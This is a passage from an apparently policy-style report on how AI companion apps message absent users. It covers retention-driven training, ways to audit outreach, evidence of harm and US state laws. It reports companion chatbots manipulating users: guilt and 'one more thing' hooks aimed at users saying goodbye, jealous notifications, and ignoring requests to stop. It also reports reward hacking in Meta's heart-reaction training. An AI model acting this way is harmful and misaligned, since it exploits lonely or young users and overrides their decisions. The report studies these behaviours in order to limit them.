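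The users in this study were language models, the conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, and the reward was a rating rather than a return visit. The study therefore shows that targeting can emerge from training on feedback, but not how often it does in real products. Williams and colleagues argue that the result matters as long as a small minority of real people give feedback in this way, which seems plausible.

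Later work at Meta used feedback from real people. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's general assistant to earn "love" reactions, the heart emoji that users can attach to a reply. They chose this signal partly because it was associated with retention. When the share of replies that a user hearted on the first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. The version with the strongest emphasis on hearts received 28% more of them.

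That version also scored worse on helpfulness and safety. When the researchers optimized too strongly for the reward, the model began ending replies with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", apparently because people often leave a heart as they sign off. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the developer intended. The experiment does not establish that the assistant singled out vulnerable users, which would be a much more serious problem, but it does show that training on a seemingly harmless signal can lead a real product to use odd emotional language.

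Han and colleagues also found that retention is hard to train on directly, because it depends on many things besides any one reply and can only be measured days later. This is somewhat reassuring for anyone worried about companions that learn directly from which users come back. It also explains why developers use quicker signals that correlate with retention, such as hearts or another message within ten minutes.

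### How much of this applies to companions

There is good evidence, from separate cases, that companies have designed chatbot replies and notifications to increase engagement or retention. Chai selected replies that kept people chatting, and more of its users came back. Twitter and LinkedIn trained the systems that decide whether to send a notification, using opens and visits as the reward. Meta trained the replies of its AI Studio characters for engagement. It also tested follow-up messages from such characters in Project Omni, whose guidelines named retention as an aim.

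Little public evidence links a specific companion's outreach to a specific training objective. Meta comes closest, because its engagement training and its test of follow-up messages involved characters from the same product. But the "continue" signal that Nie and colleagues describe covers only the ten minutes after a reply, so it would not by itself reward a message that brought someone back after three days. Their breadth measure might, because it rises when people use the characters more regularly. If Meta had tested a model that also wrote follow-ups, a version whose follow-ups brought more people back could have scored higher on that measure. This is an inference, and nobody has shown that Meta ran such a test.

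The claim that "I miss you" messages come from training a companion app to maximise how often users return is also an inference. A writer could have composed the line by hand, or a language model could have produced it because lonely characters in novels talk that way. The messages alone cannot show which explanation is right. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) uses real transcripts to estimate how Character.AI, Replika and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 respond when users express vulnerability. Estimates like these can reveal a consistent pattern of behaviour, but different training objectives could produce the same pattern. Only the company's records would show which objective it used.

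The commercial incentive is still strong and the methods are public, so a regulator doesn't need to wait for proof that a particular company has combined those methods. A rule about training objectives would place little burden on companies that don't train their outreach on whether users return.

### Three ways to change the objective

**Changing the reward** would deal most directly with the problem in the invented example. The developer would subtract something for regretted visits, mutes and complaints, so that the policy stopped writing to people who wished it wouldn't. But it is hard to find out which visits people regret. Few users answer surveys, those who feel worst may be the least likely to, and ratings given straight after a conversation can be higher than the ones people would give later. The developer would also choose how much to subtract, and could truthfully say that it counts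 regret while setting the penalty so low that the system still sends nearly every message.

**Capping the send policy** means enforcing a limit on how many messages the system can send. Twitter's system had a daily cap for each type of user. The researchers raised the cap in some tests, reasoning that a good enough policy would not need one. A cap that a company sets for itself may therefore not last.

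A cap on the total number of messages still lets a system send more to some people and fewer to others. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes Horizon, a reinforcement-learning platform from Facebook, whose notification policy had a controller that kept the overall sending rate close to that of the system it replaced. With only the total held steady, a million messages a day could mean one each for a million people, or ten each for the 100,000 who respond most. A limit for each user prevents this. With at most one message a week, the two people in the invented example would get the same number, despite the large difference in what they are worth to the company.

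A cap on messages per user still leaves the timing to the policy. If someone is most likely to give in late on Sunday night, a policy rewarded when users return will tend to send its weekly message then. The cap also blocks some messages that people would have liked, but it doesn't require measuring regret, and outsiders can test it.

**Keeping return rates out of training** would remove the reason to save the message for Sunday night. The company could still write to absent users, but it could not train the companion's words or the send policy on whether they came back. The rule would also have to cover choices people make by hand. Otherwise, a company that trained only on politeness could write twenty versions of a message and keep the one that brought back the most people, with much the same result. LinkedIn's engineers used to spend one to three weeks adjusting their threshold in live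 tests, and Chai compared whole systems by how many users returned.

Another weakness is that a developer barred from using return visits as a signal can use hearts or quick replies instead, which tend to rise along with them. Banning every signal associated with retention would go too far, since people also return to things that are good for them, and developers would lose much of what they know about which messages are welcome. A narrower rule would bar companies from training, selecting or tuning outreach based on whether the recipient came back, but let them ask recipients whether they wanted the message. Checking compliance would require access to training records and test results, which outsiders rarely have.

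The narrower rule removes a reason to pick the moment when a person is weakest, and the cap for each user limits the damage if the company breaks that rule or finds a substitute. If a regulator could have only one of them, the cap would be the better choice, because it applies regardless of what the company has trained the system to do.

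## Checking what companion apps send

An outsider can test whether a companion app obeys a cap on messages without seeing the company's code. The tester opens an account, chats for a while, then stops writing and records every message the app sends. The closest published studies had wider aims, so their findings on outreach are incomplete.

### Five apps on factory-reset phones

Rauh and colleagues ran the most controlled of these tests in November 2025. From a list of more than 130 apps, they chose the five most widely used ones that focus on simulated relationships and let users customise the characters: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. They installed them on factory-reset Google Pixel 6a phones, using accounts that could not be traced to any team member. One researcher followed a script through sign-up, free use and paid use. The team left each app unused for 4 hours and for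 25 hours, noted any notifications, then reopened it and sent a message. The longer gap is just long enough to catch a message scheduled for after a day of silence.

All five apps gave users a reason to come back regularly. Some offered daily rewards, and others sent notifications or had the character express worry that the user had been away. Linky stood out for sending dozens of notifications a day, most of them sexually suggestive. To turn them off, users had to find at least four settings on two screens.

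Each of the five apps had at least one default setting that worked against the user, such as a public profile, a paid chat model or notifications turned on. They did not necessarily all have notifications on by default. An auditor has to decide in advance whether test accounts will accept the in-app currency that Linky and Paradot give users for enabling notifications, because accounts that refuse it may receive far fewer messages.

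The study's main limit is that it covers new users over short absences. An app that waits three days before writing, or writes only to people who have chatted for weeks, would have appeared to send no messages. Rauh and colleagues acknowledge that short walk-throughs can't reveal behaviour that emerges over longer use. They also counted design features rather than messages, so readers can't use their totals to rank the apps by how much they send.

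### What long-term users report

Interviews can provide evidence about long relationships, which tests with new accounts miss. Chen and Hiniker interviewed 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion when they were about 18 to 25. Thirteen also shared excerpts from their chats, so the researchers could read the companions' exact words.

The woman whose companion messaged her while she was visiting her boyfriend was not one of the thirteen, so her memory is the only source for the wording of those notifications. She had told the companion about her boyfriend earlier, and it had responded so jealously that she began calling him her "boy best friend". In one notification during the visit, the companion asked why she was "with a person and not me right now". A new test account would probably never have received this message, because the companion would not have been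 told about a boyfriend.

A sample like this can show what kinds of message reach people and how they take them, but not how common the messages are. One woman in sixteen can't be generalized to 6% of users, because Chen and Hiniker recruited through Reddit, Discord and the Chinese app RedNote, and approached some people because they had already posted about their companions. The participants also chose which excerpts to share, in response to prompts about key moments such as a bedtime conversation, so a dull notification that someone swiped away would be unlikely to turn up. The sixteen people used more than a dozen systems between them, so each app had too few users to compare it with another.

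The interviews are most useful to an auditor as a source of test scripts. For example, an auditor might have some test accounts mention a partner before they stop messaging the companion.

### Test accounts posing as children

ParentsTogether Action, working with another American campaign group, the Heat Initiative, had already combined invented users with longer conversations. For its report *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025), adult researchers played five fictional children aged 12 to 15 and spent about 50 hours talking to 50 characters on Character.AI. When the researchers took breaks, many of the characters sent messages prompting them to return. One character sent a "14-year-old" notifications saying that she "was growing impatient". Another "child" stopped replying and got several emails.

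The groups published their transcripts, so others can check how they interpreted them. But they did not vary the length of the breaks or report how many return messages each account received. They logged 173 instances of "emotional manipulation and addiction", a category that covers much besides outreach, such as characters claiming to be human. The testers also played along with some dramatic storylines, which may have influenced the notifications.

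A test built around phone notifications can easily miss emails. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Her daughter was unraveling, and she didn’t know why* (2025), a story from *The Washington Post*, describes a mother who searched her 11-year-old's phone and found several emails from Character.AI, including one with the subject line "Jump back in".

### A protocol for testing outreach

Suppose a regulator limits companions to one unsolicited message a week, and none after a user asks them to stop. An auditor could test both rules by giving test accounts realistic chat histories, randomly assigning how each account's last conversation ends, and then leaving the accounts idle.

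**Account histories.** Auditors need at least two accounts, one that has exchanged only a few messages and one with several weeks of daily conversation. Meta's Project Omni had a five-message threshold, so an account that had sent a character only four messages would have received no unprompted messages, however long the auditor waited. *CompanionSafe* (2026) tested ten language models in companion roles and found that safety risks rose over multiple turns. That result concerns replies, and outreach may not follow the same pattern, but it is a good reason not to test only new accounts.

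Writing weeks of conversation by hand is slow, so a language model can play the user instead. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) used this method to collect 1,674 dialogues between simulated people and Replika. The auditor should use the same scripts in every group, so that any differences in the messages the app sends are due to the ending and not to what the simulated user said.

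**Endings.** The table sets out four.

| Group | Last thing the tester does | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | Closes the app without comment | How often the app writes to someone who has gone quiet |
| Goodbye | Tells the companion they are leaving for good | Whether a stated wish to leave changes what the app sends |
| Stop | Writes "stop messaging me" in the chat | Whether a request made in the chat reaches the send policy |
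| Settings | Turns off every message setting in the app | Whether the settings cover all channels, including email |

The silence group is the comparison for the other three. If none of the "stop" accounts receives a message, the app may have honoured the request, or it may not have planned to message them anyway. The only way to tell is to check whether the silent accounts received messages.

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues tested six apps by saying goodbye and looking at the immediate reply. This test also covers the following weeks. For some accounts in the goodbye group, testers should also start the account deletion process. When Rauh and colleagues announced that they were deleting the apps, Nomi's character begged them not to go, while HiWaifu's tried mild guilt and then walked away. The company itself may also appeal to the relationship.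 *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) quotes a Character.AI pop-up warning people who try to delete their accounts that they will lose "the love that we shared".

The "stop" group matters because a companion can agree to stop and then continue. One of Chen and Hiniker's interviewees told her companion to stop making sexual remarks, and it apologised but then started again. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), teenagers describe a chatbot continuing after an explicit refusal. Both cases happened inside a conversation. The risk may be greater when the companion messages first, because the model that agrees to stop can be separate from the program that schedules messages, and that program may never receive the request.

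**Length of silence.** A test of thirty days without opening the app also covers every shorter absence. The tester should not open the app during that time, since doing so may restart its timer. Some messages may appear in the chat without triggering a notification, so the tester should open the app once at the end and record what is there.

**Logging.** For each message, the auditor needs the exact text, arrival time, channel, apparent sender and a screenshot. The log should also record the app version, the phone's settings, the country and the character. The auditor can't check a weekly limit without reliable times, and a company can easily dispute a message if there is no screenshot of it.

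Two people should code the messages independently, without knowing which group each account belonged to. Some questions are factual, such as whether a message came after a request to stop, but others require judgement, such as whether a message pressures the user. In a sample message from Meta's project, published by SiliconANGLE, a character hopes the user had a pleasant day and asks about new favourite soundtracks. Few people would call that pressure, and most would say that "she was growing impatient" is, but many messages will fall in between.

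Coders can disagree badly about such things. In Rauh and colleagues' study, annotators disagreed on about 6% of items on average, but on 12% in the catch-all category for manipulative designs. In *Where the Evidence Lives* (Ikeda and Ishikawa, 2026), two people judged whether one entry in a companion's memory made another redundant. Given identical instructions, they agreed on 58 of 100 pairs, barely better than chance. Using a language model doesn't remove the problem. The model in that study marked 5.8% of 398 pairs as redundant when the instructions were in Japanese, and 0.3% when they were in English. Judging redundancy is different from judging tone, but an auditor should still test the categories on a small batch first and publish the rate of disagreement. A ban that depends only on the factual questions will be much easier to enforce.

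### If none of thirty accounts receives a message

Suppose an auditor puts 30 established accounts in the "stop" group and none of them receives a message in thirty days. The company will probably say that it has passed. But if p is the share of all such accounts that would receive a prohibited message, the chance that 30 independent accounts all receive none is (1 − p)³⁰. The highest value of p that is still reasonably compatible with the result, at the usual 95% level of confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

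(1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

The true rate could therefore still be about 10%. If 100,000 people had asked the app to stop, nearly 10,000 of them could be getting messages anyway. Dividing three by the number of accounts gives a quick approximation of the upper limit. Lowering that limit to 5% takes 59 accounts with no prohibited message, and lowering it to 1% takes 299.

Splitting the accounts into groups makes the results less certain. If an auditor splits 30 accounts into three groups of ten and none receives a message, the true rate in each group could still be as high as 26%. Testing every combination of two histories and four endings with 30 accounts each would take 240 accounts for a single app. An auditor who can't run that many would do better to put most of the accounts in the "stop" group and fewer in the silence group than to spread them evenly.

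The formula also assumes that the accounts are independent. If all thirty use the same character, the same script and the same version of the app, they may all pass or all fail, and the result is weak evidence about other users. No formula is needed to show a breach if the rule is that nobody who has asked for silence may receive a message, because one well-documented message is enough.

### How an audit can mislead

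Personalisation is the hardest problem in designing these tests. Rauh and colleagues registered on Linky as a man who wanted to chat with women, and they note that other settings might have produced different content. A send policy that learns from behaviour may also send the most messages to people who have answered earlier ones. Test accounts that ignore every notification would then receive fewer messages, so some accounts should answer a few before going silent.

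Companies also run several versions at once, as Chai did in its A/B tests, so two identical test accounts could be treated differently, and the auditor can't see which version each account is getting. Opening accounts on different days and in different places helps a little, but it won't reveal a version that the company shows to 1% of users.

Audit results can also be out of date by the time they are published. Rauh and colleagues describe their findings, published in May 2026, as a snapshot of November 2025. On 24 November 2025, Character.AI began removing under-18s' ability to chat with its characters, so nobody can now repeat the campaign groups' test in its original form. An old audit can still be good evidence of what a company did at the time, but an auditor has to repeat the test, preferably without announcing the date, to establish that the company is keeping to a limit now.

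It may also be unclear who sent a message. Linky lets human users write to each other, and its notifications don't clearly distinguish their messages from those of AI characters. If half of the messages came from real people, a limit on AI outreach would not apply to that half. The auditor can't determine the sender from the phone, but can code it as "unclear" and report the total with and without those messages.

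### What only the provider's records can settle

Test accounts show what an app can send, but not how many real users receive such messages or whether the heaviest or loneliest users get more than others. Researchers can learn this only from the company's delivery logs, since reading the source code, as Feng and colleagues did, doesn't show it either.

For their study, Ikeda and Ishikawa built Lita, a companion that could write first, and ran it for about a month with nine colleagues and a pilot account. Lita's program generated 57,038 candidate thoughts and sent 441 of them, fewer than 1%, as unprompted messages. A separate call to a language model screened the candidates, with instructions to hold back when in doubt. Someone watching a phone would have seen only the 441 messages, and could not have told whether the screening was strict or the program had generated few candidates. The logs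 also show that users answered 22.4% of the unprompted messages within an hour, compared with 72.6% of Lita's replies to their own messages.

The same study shows why an auditor should ask for a company's records and not only for its description of how the system works. Two of Lita's three memory stores were supposed to strengthen an entry whenever a similar one came in. This never happened, because the code compared entries by splitting them at spaces, and the Japanese text had none. The users didn't notice, and the developers found out only when they audited the logs months later. A company could likewise believe that its app honours requests to stop when the code for this has never run.

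Some regulators can require companies to disclose internal information. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, can issue notices backed by civil penalties, and in October 2025 it sent them to Character.AI, Chai, Nomi and Chub AI. The answers, summarised in eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, contain facts that test accounts could not have revealed, such as that Nomi and Chub AI had no staff dedicated to trust and safety. The power is limited because companies can leave the country, as Chub AI did in response. The topics eSafety lists include age checks, training data and the handling of harmful prompts, but not outreach. In a future notice, eSafety could ask how many unsolicited messages a company sent, broken down by how long the user had been away, and how many went to people who had asked it to stop.

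Logs can also be incomplete, by accident or on purpose. To check for gaps, the auditor can compare the company's records with the messages the test accounts received, since it knows exactly what arrived on those phones and when. The company should not learn which accounts are the test accounts until it has handed over the records.

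## Judging whether outreach harms users

Delivery logs can record how many messages a company sent and how many people came back, but not whether those people were better or worse off as a result. Researchers would need to define harm and compare these users with similar users who received no such messages. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for AI companions. For now, anyone setting a limit has to rely on related research, such as studies of how companions respond when users say goodbye and how a month of talking to a warm chatbot affects people.

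### What would count as harm

The simplest harm is a visit the user regrets. For example, someone might open the app at 11 p.m. because their companion messaged them, stay until 1:30 a.m. and wish they had gone to bed. The main advantage of using regret as a measure is that users judge the harm for themselves. But it can miss harm to people who have become very attached to their companion, because they may not regret any of their visits.

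A user can grow more attached to a companion without benefiting from it. The attachment is harmful when the user feels worse without the companion but no less lonely or anxious with it. Missing the companion isn't enough to show harm, because people also miss their friends and are still better off for having them.

Visits also take time. An hour with a companion may replace sleep or an evening with friends, or it may only replace scrolling that the user won't miss, so the same message can harm some users and not others.

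If a user who is trying to stop using a companion app has told it to leave them alone and it messages them anyway, the company has overridden their decision, even if they enjoy the conversation that follows. A regulator can forbid this without waiting for a study of its effects. Evidence matters more for the much larger group of users who have stopped writing without saying whether they want to be contacted.

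### Keeping people who are saying goodbye

The best-known experiments concern what happens when a user tries to leave a conversation. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas and two co-authors had GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four messages with a companion and then said goodbye. They did this 200 times on each of six apps and checked the 1,200 replies for manipulation, such as making the user feel guilty, ignoring the goodbye or hinting at something the user would miss by leaving.

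The share of manipulative replies was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai, averaging 37.4% across the five apps. The sixth app, Flourish, which is designed for wellbeing, produced none, and including it would lower the average to 31%. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) disclose in *AI for Proactive Mental Health* that De Freitas advises the company behind Flourish and holds shares in it. This is a reason for someone else to try to replicate the Flourish result, but it doesn't affect the figures for the other five.

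To find out whether such replies work, the researchers had 1,161 adults talk for 15 minutes to a chatbot called Jessie and then say goodbye. People who got a plain farewell sent 0.23 further messages on average and stayed for 16 seconds. When Jessie answered that there was "one more thing" to say before they left, people sent 3.60 messages and stayed for 98 seconds. Four other tactics, including a guilt appeal and pretending to grab the user's arm, led to between 0.93 and 1.59 messages.

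Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" reply. Anger accounted for some of the extra messages across all the tactics, as people wrote back to object. Enjoyment explained none of the increase. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued after the goodbye, and in three-quarters of them the person said again that they were leaving. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, those who got the curiosity hook expected no more enjoyment from carrying on than those who got a plain goodbye. It made no difference whether they had talked to the chatbot for five minutes or fifteen.

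Another 1,137 people only read one of these exchanges and said how they would react. The needy reply ("I exist solely for you, remember?") made them much more inclined to give up the app and warn others about it. The curiosity hook, which had held people longest, made them no more inclined to do either than a neutral goodbye did, although they rated it as more manipulative. A regulator who relied on complaints would therefore mostly hear about clumsier tactics like the needy reply.

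These experiments tested whether a companion can keep people from leaving a conversation, not whether it can bring them back. The participants were already in the conversation, with an unfinished thought on the screen, and many answered out of politeness. Someone who gets a notification while cooking dinner can ignore it without being rude. This suggests that notifications have a weaker effect, but people may feel more drawn to a companion they have talked to for a year than to one they met fifteen minutes ago. A curiosity hook would fit easily into a notification, but nobody has published how well it works there.

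The potential harm also differs. Jessie's hook took less than a minute and a half of people's time, whereas a message that ends someone's three-week break from an app could harm them far more.

### Wanting more while liking less

Psychologists distinguish "liking", the pleasure an experience gives, from "wanting", the drive to have it again. The two usually go together, but in addiction wanting can persist after liking fades, so that a gambler keeps playing even though the games no longer give much pleasure.

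In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues looked for the same split in people who talk to chatbots. They ran two randomised trials with 3,534 UK adults. In the main trial, 2,028 people were asked to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The other 1,506 had a single session and answered questions again a month later.

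The researchers controlled the chatbot's warmth with a steering vector, a set of numbers they added to the model's internal calculations. At one extreme the chatbot was formal and distant, and at the other it joked, claimed to have feelings and showed a personal interest in the user. Unlike a written instruction, the vector kept working when someone asked the chatbot to behave differently.

After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking chatbots 11 points more engaging than the distant ones on a 0–100 scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people had come to find the distant chatbots more engaging. But wanting, as measured by sadness that the week's conversations were over, was about 6 points higher among people with a relationship-seeking chatbot, and this gap widened during the month. These people were also more inclined to seek AI companionship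 in future.

After four weeks, people with the relationship-seeking chatbots did not do discernibly better than people with the distant ones on measures of depression, anxiety, loneliness and social connection. Their mood was slightly better straight after a conversation, but this effect shrank over time. Those who had discussed their feelings ended up with very slightly worse emotional health than those who had discussed government policy.

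For 23% of participants, sadness at parting rose while liking fell. Ordinary variation in these feelings would put some people in that group whichever chatbot they had, so the comparison between randomised groups is more informative. Relationship-seeking chatbots produced about one extra case of this pattern for every 23 people, or one for every 11 when the conversations were also emotional.

The sadness result warrants caution because it rests on a single question, and the increase came mainly in the final week, when people were about to lose the chatbot. The researchers also paid participants to complete their sessions, so attendance doesn't show who would have come back voluntarily. They did not test messages sent between sessions.

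Still, the results matter for outreach because a message is most likely to bring back someone who wants to return, whether or not they will enjoy being back.

The trials also complicate any plan to ban only clingy messages, because the messages that work best on people may be fairly mild. Attachment peaked with a moderately warm chatbot, and the warmest version put people off, much as the needy farewell did in the experiments by De Freitas and colleagues.

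### Lost company and lost sleep

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best causal evidence that AI can displace human company. The researchers randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks or, as a comparison, one day, and used software to block more than thirty assistants during that time.

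The two-week group became less lonely than the comparison group, by a modest 0.10 standard deviations, and saw more people in person. Some wrote that they had asked friends or colleagues things they would normally ask a chatbot. Among the 442 people who answered the follow-up survey two weeks after the ban ended, the two-week group was still less lonely. The group's general mood did not improve.

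But these were not companion users, and productivity was the most frequent use for 84% of them. They also knew which group they were in, which may have affected their answers. If getting help with a spreadsheet can replace other people's company, an app that people open to talk to somebody plausibly could too, but the experiment doesn't show this.

The evidence on companions themselves is weaker. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. In the second survey, people who were more involved with their chatbots spent less time with other people, and those who spent less time with other people had lower wellbeing. Both links were small. Because the survey measured chatbot involvement and time with other people at the same time, loneliness may have led people to the chatbots rather than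 resulted from using them. Nearly two-thirds of the original group had also dropped out.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned some participants to use Replika for at least ten minutes a day for three weeks and others to play word games. It found no significant effect on loneliness, social health or relationships, though ten minutes a day may be too little to displace much. After one and two weeks, the Replika users reported a stronger desire to connect with others, which could be a healthy sign or a sign that something was missing.

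The harm seems to depend less on the message than on what follows it. A message at six in the evening that leads to a short chat does the user almost no harm, while the same message at one in the morning may deprive them of two hours of sleep. Companies already have the relevant records, since they log when they send each message and how long the user then stays.

### What outreach might do for people

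Earlier interviews and the open-source projects showed that some people want to hear from their companions. The people outreach might help most are often the least likely to write first. Someone who is depressed or newly widowed may not contact anyone for days.

Human outreach can help such people. *Interventions to reduce social isolation and loneliness among minority ethnic populations* describes a 2021 trial in which Kahlon and colleagues arranged phone calls to 240 older adults from laypeople trained in empathetic conversation. The callers rang daily for the first five days, then as often as each person wished. Over four weeks, average loneliness fell from 6.5 to 5.2 on a standard scale, and from 6.5 to 6.3 among people who got no calls. This is a substantial effect for such a cheap programme. But the callers were human and had been trained to pass on worries about food, money or safety.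 They also let each person decide how often they rang, which a companion app could easily copy.

Whether a machine can do the same is unclear. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, cites experiments in which talking to an AI companion temporarily relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a human stranger. It also cites a study in which daily texting with a randomly assigned human peer reduced loneliness more than texting with an AI. However, the human pairs had met briefly beforehand, so the comparison somewhat favored them.

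Gou, Lefebvre and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults*, pooled eight randomised trials, mostly of robots, with 611 participants and found a small reduction in depression. Only three trials measured loneliness, and their combined result was compatible with a large benefit, a large harm or no effect. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* reports more promising results for voice assistants, including a study in which 50 older people who lived alone used one twice a day and loneliness fell significantly among those with an enhanced routine. That study is probably also one of Gou and colleagues' three loneliness trials, so it shouldn't be counted twice.

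Trials of apps that message users first have tested the whole app, not the messages separately. Cachia and colleagues randomly gave some of 486 American students access to Flourish, which can send daily reminders and check-ins to users who opt in. Over six weeks, the students with the app did slightly better on loneliness, belonging and positive mood, but not on depression or anxiety. The trial can't show whether the check-ins contributed. The other students were on a waiting list and got nothing, so any kind of attention might have produced some of the difference. Two of the researchers work for the company.

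Check-ins can also help with things other than loneliness. In *Having Lunch Now* (2026), Abbas, Wohn and colleagues gave 12 graduate students an agent that asked about their plans every morning and how the day had gone every evening. The two-week study produced 336 conversations, one for each check-in. Students adopted suggestions they found useful, corrected the agent's assumptions and noticed habits they wanted to change. They also resisted or disengaged at times, and the agent was sometimes rigid or promised things it couldn't do. The study shows that people will work with such an agent, but it had no comparison group, so it can't show that the agent improved their lives.

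The people with most to gain from outreach may have few alternatives. In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) followed 18 Americans who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support, often because they couldn't afford therapy or didn't want to burden their friends. One, who had given up therapy partly because of the cost, said that having somewhere to talk felt "a lot less lonely". Others described becoming dependent and continuing to use the chatbots despite their worries. A ban on all outreach would still leave such people free to open the app themselves, as these 18 did, but they would lose the occasional message on a day when they couldn't bring themselves to write.

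A user's return after a message does not prove that the message helped. In *Impact of Push Notifications on Physical Activity and Sodium Intake*, Golbus, Dorsch and colleagues (2026) tested app notifications on 287 people with high blood pressure. Four times a day for up to six months, a program decided at random whether to send each person a notification about exercise or salt. The salt notifications nearly doubled use of the app in the following hour but did not lead people to report more low-salt food choices over the next day. The exercise notifications did not make people walk more in the next hour.

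The notifications may have worked more slowly, since the programme as a whole did improve diet and activity. But if opening the app is a poor measure of whether a health message has worked, it is unlikely to be a better measure of how a companion's message saying it misses someone affects that person.

### The missing trial

The closest thing to a trial of companion outreach is Ikeda and Ishikawa's month-long test of Lita. All nine colleagues used the version that messaged first, so there was no comparison group. They also did not become very attached to Lita. Six of the nine described Lita as someone they didn't really know yet, and one chose the word "passer-by".

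Companies are far better equipped to run a trial. *HGenPush* (2026) reports a live comparison of two notification systems at Kuaishou, a Chinese video app. The new system raised daily users by 0.18% and time spent in the app by 0.15%. The main results all concern usage. A company that can detect changes that small could also find out whether users were glad to have come back by asking them.

A trial could take users who already get messages and withhold them from a random half for at least four weeks. Nobody would receive more outreach than before, so the trial would be easier to justify than one that starts messaging people who weren't being contacted. Researchers have already run similar trials on marketing from betting companies. The trial would exclude anyone who had asked the app to stop, and they would get no messages. With enough participants, a third group could receive a neutral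 message ("I'm here if you'd like to talk") instead of an emotional one, to separate the effect of being contacted from the effect of the wording.

Suppose that 20% of absent users return in a given week without a message and 23% with one. The number of people needed in each group is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two return rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For return rates of 0.20 and 0.23, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.337 / 0.0009, or about 2,900 people per group. An app with millions of users can enroll that many people far more easily than a university can.

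Such a trial would show that the messages bring back about 88 extra people in a group of 2,900. The return rate alone would not show harm, since all 88 might have been glad to come back. But if 4% of the unmessaged group return and regret it, and a third of the extra visits are also regretted, the figure in the messaged group rises to 5%. Detecting that difference takes about 6,700 people per group. A trial just large enough to prove that outreach brings people back would therefore probably miss it, and the company could truthfully report that it had found no significant harm.

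Wellbeing is easier to study in one respect, because everyone has a score, including people who don't return. With 2,900 people per group, researchers could detect an average difference of about 0.07 standard deviations. Giving up AI altogether for two weeks changed loneliness by 0.10, so the effect of one message a week might well be too small to detect.

| Possible harm | What to measure | When |
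|---|---|---|
| Regretted visits | Share of everyone in the group who made a visit they wish they hadn't | The next day and two weeks later |
| Attachment without benefit | Sadness without the companion, enjoyment with it, and loneliness | Weekly |
| Lost sleep or company | Hours slept and time spent with other people | Short daily surveys |
| A failed attempt to stop | Whether people who planned to cut down did so | At the end and a month later |

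The analysis has to include everyone in each group, not only those who came back. Messages change who returns, so the returning users in one group differ from those in the other, and comparing only them could make outreach look better or worse than it is.

A survey invitation inside the app would itself bring people back. Researchers should instead send it to both groups by email or text, and pay people the same whether or not they have used the companion. Otherwise they would hear mostly from satisfied users and miss those who had left.

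People who are trying to cut down will be hard to study because there may be few of them. If they make up 5% of users, a group of 2,900 contains only 145, and the trial could detect an increase in their return rate only if the rate rose from 20% to about 34%. Researchers would have to recruit extra people who say at the start that they want to use the app less. They should also show every participant how to turn the messages off, even if this makes the measured effect smaller.

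The design that Golbus and colleagues used can also test the effect of a message's timing, and with fewer people. *How Notifications Affect Engagement With a Behavior Change App* describes a similar trial of *Drink Less*, an app for heavy drinkers. Each evening, researchers randomly chose which of 350 new users would get a notification at eight, then measured whether each user opened the app within the hour. A companion company could likewise choose at random whether to message each user at noon or at ten at night, and compare how late people stayed up. Each person would get both kinds of message many times, and so serve as their own comparison. The design doesn't work for attachment or loneliness, which build up over weeks and can't be traced to any one message.

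A company might not want to run a trial whose result could lead it to lose users. A regulator could ask to see the outreach tests the company has already run and require it to add questions about regret and sleep to the next one.

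## What companion laws already require

Twelve US states have laws on companion chatbots, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). All twelve require companies to disclose that the chatbot is an AI and to refer users who mention suicide to crisis services. Rules on inducing users to return mostly protect minors, and the most specific ones take effect in 2027. As of December 2026, therefore, general consumer law is the main constraint on a provider that messages adults who have been away.

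### Washington: prompting a minor to return

The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) comes closest to naming unsolicited outreach. It requires companies to take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques", which cause a chatbot to engage in or prolong an emotional relationship with a minor. The first technique it lists is "reminding or prompting the user to return for emotional support or companionship".

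This wording covers replies as well as messages the companion sends first, so it could apply to a companion that asks a departing teenager to come back later and talk. But it doesn't obviously cover a notification that her free coins expire tonight, because the coins are neither emotional support nor companionship. A court could still treat that notification as manipulative, since the list of examples is not exhaustive.

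The list also includes statements designed to suggest that a minor needs to return frequently. Another item covers simulated loneliness or guilt, but only when the user has indicated a wish to end the conversation, use the app less or delete the account. Someone who stops writing has not indicated any of these wishes, so an "I miss you" message three days later would be covered only if it fell under another item.

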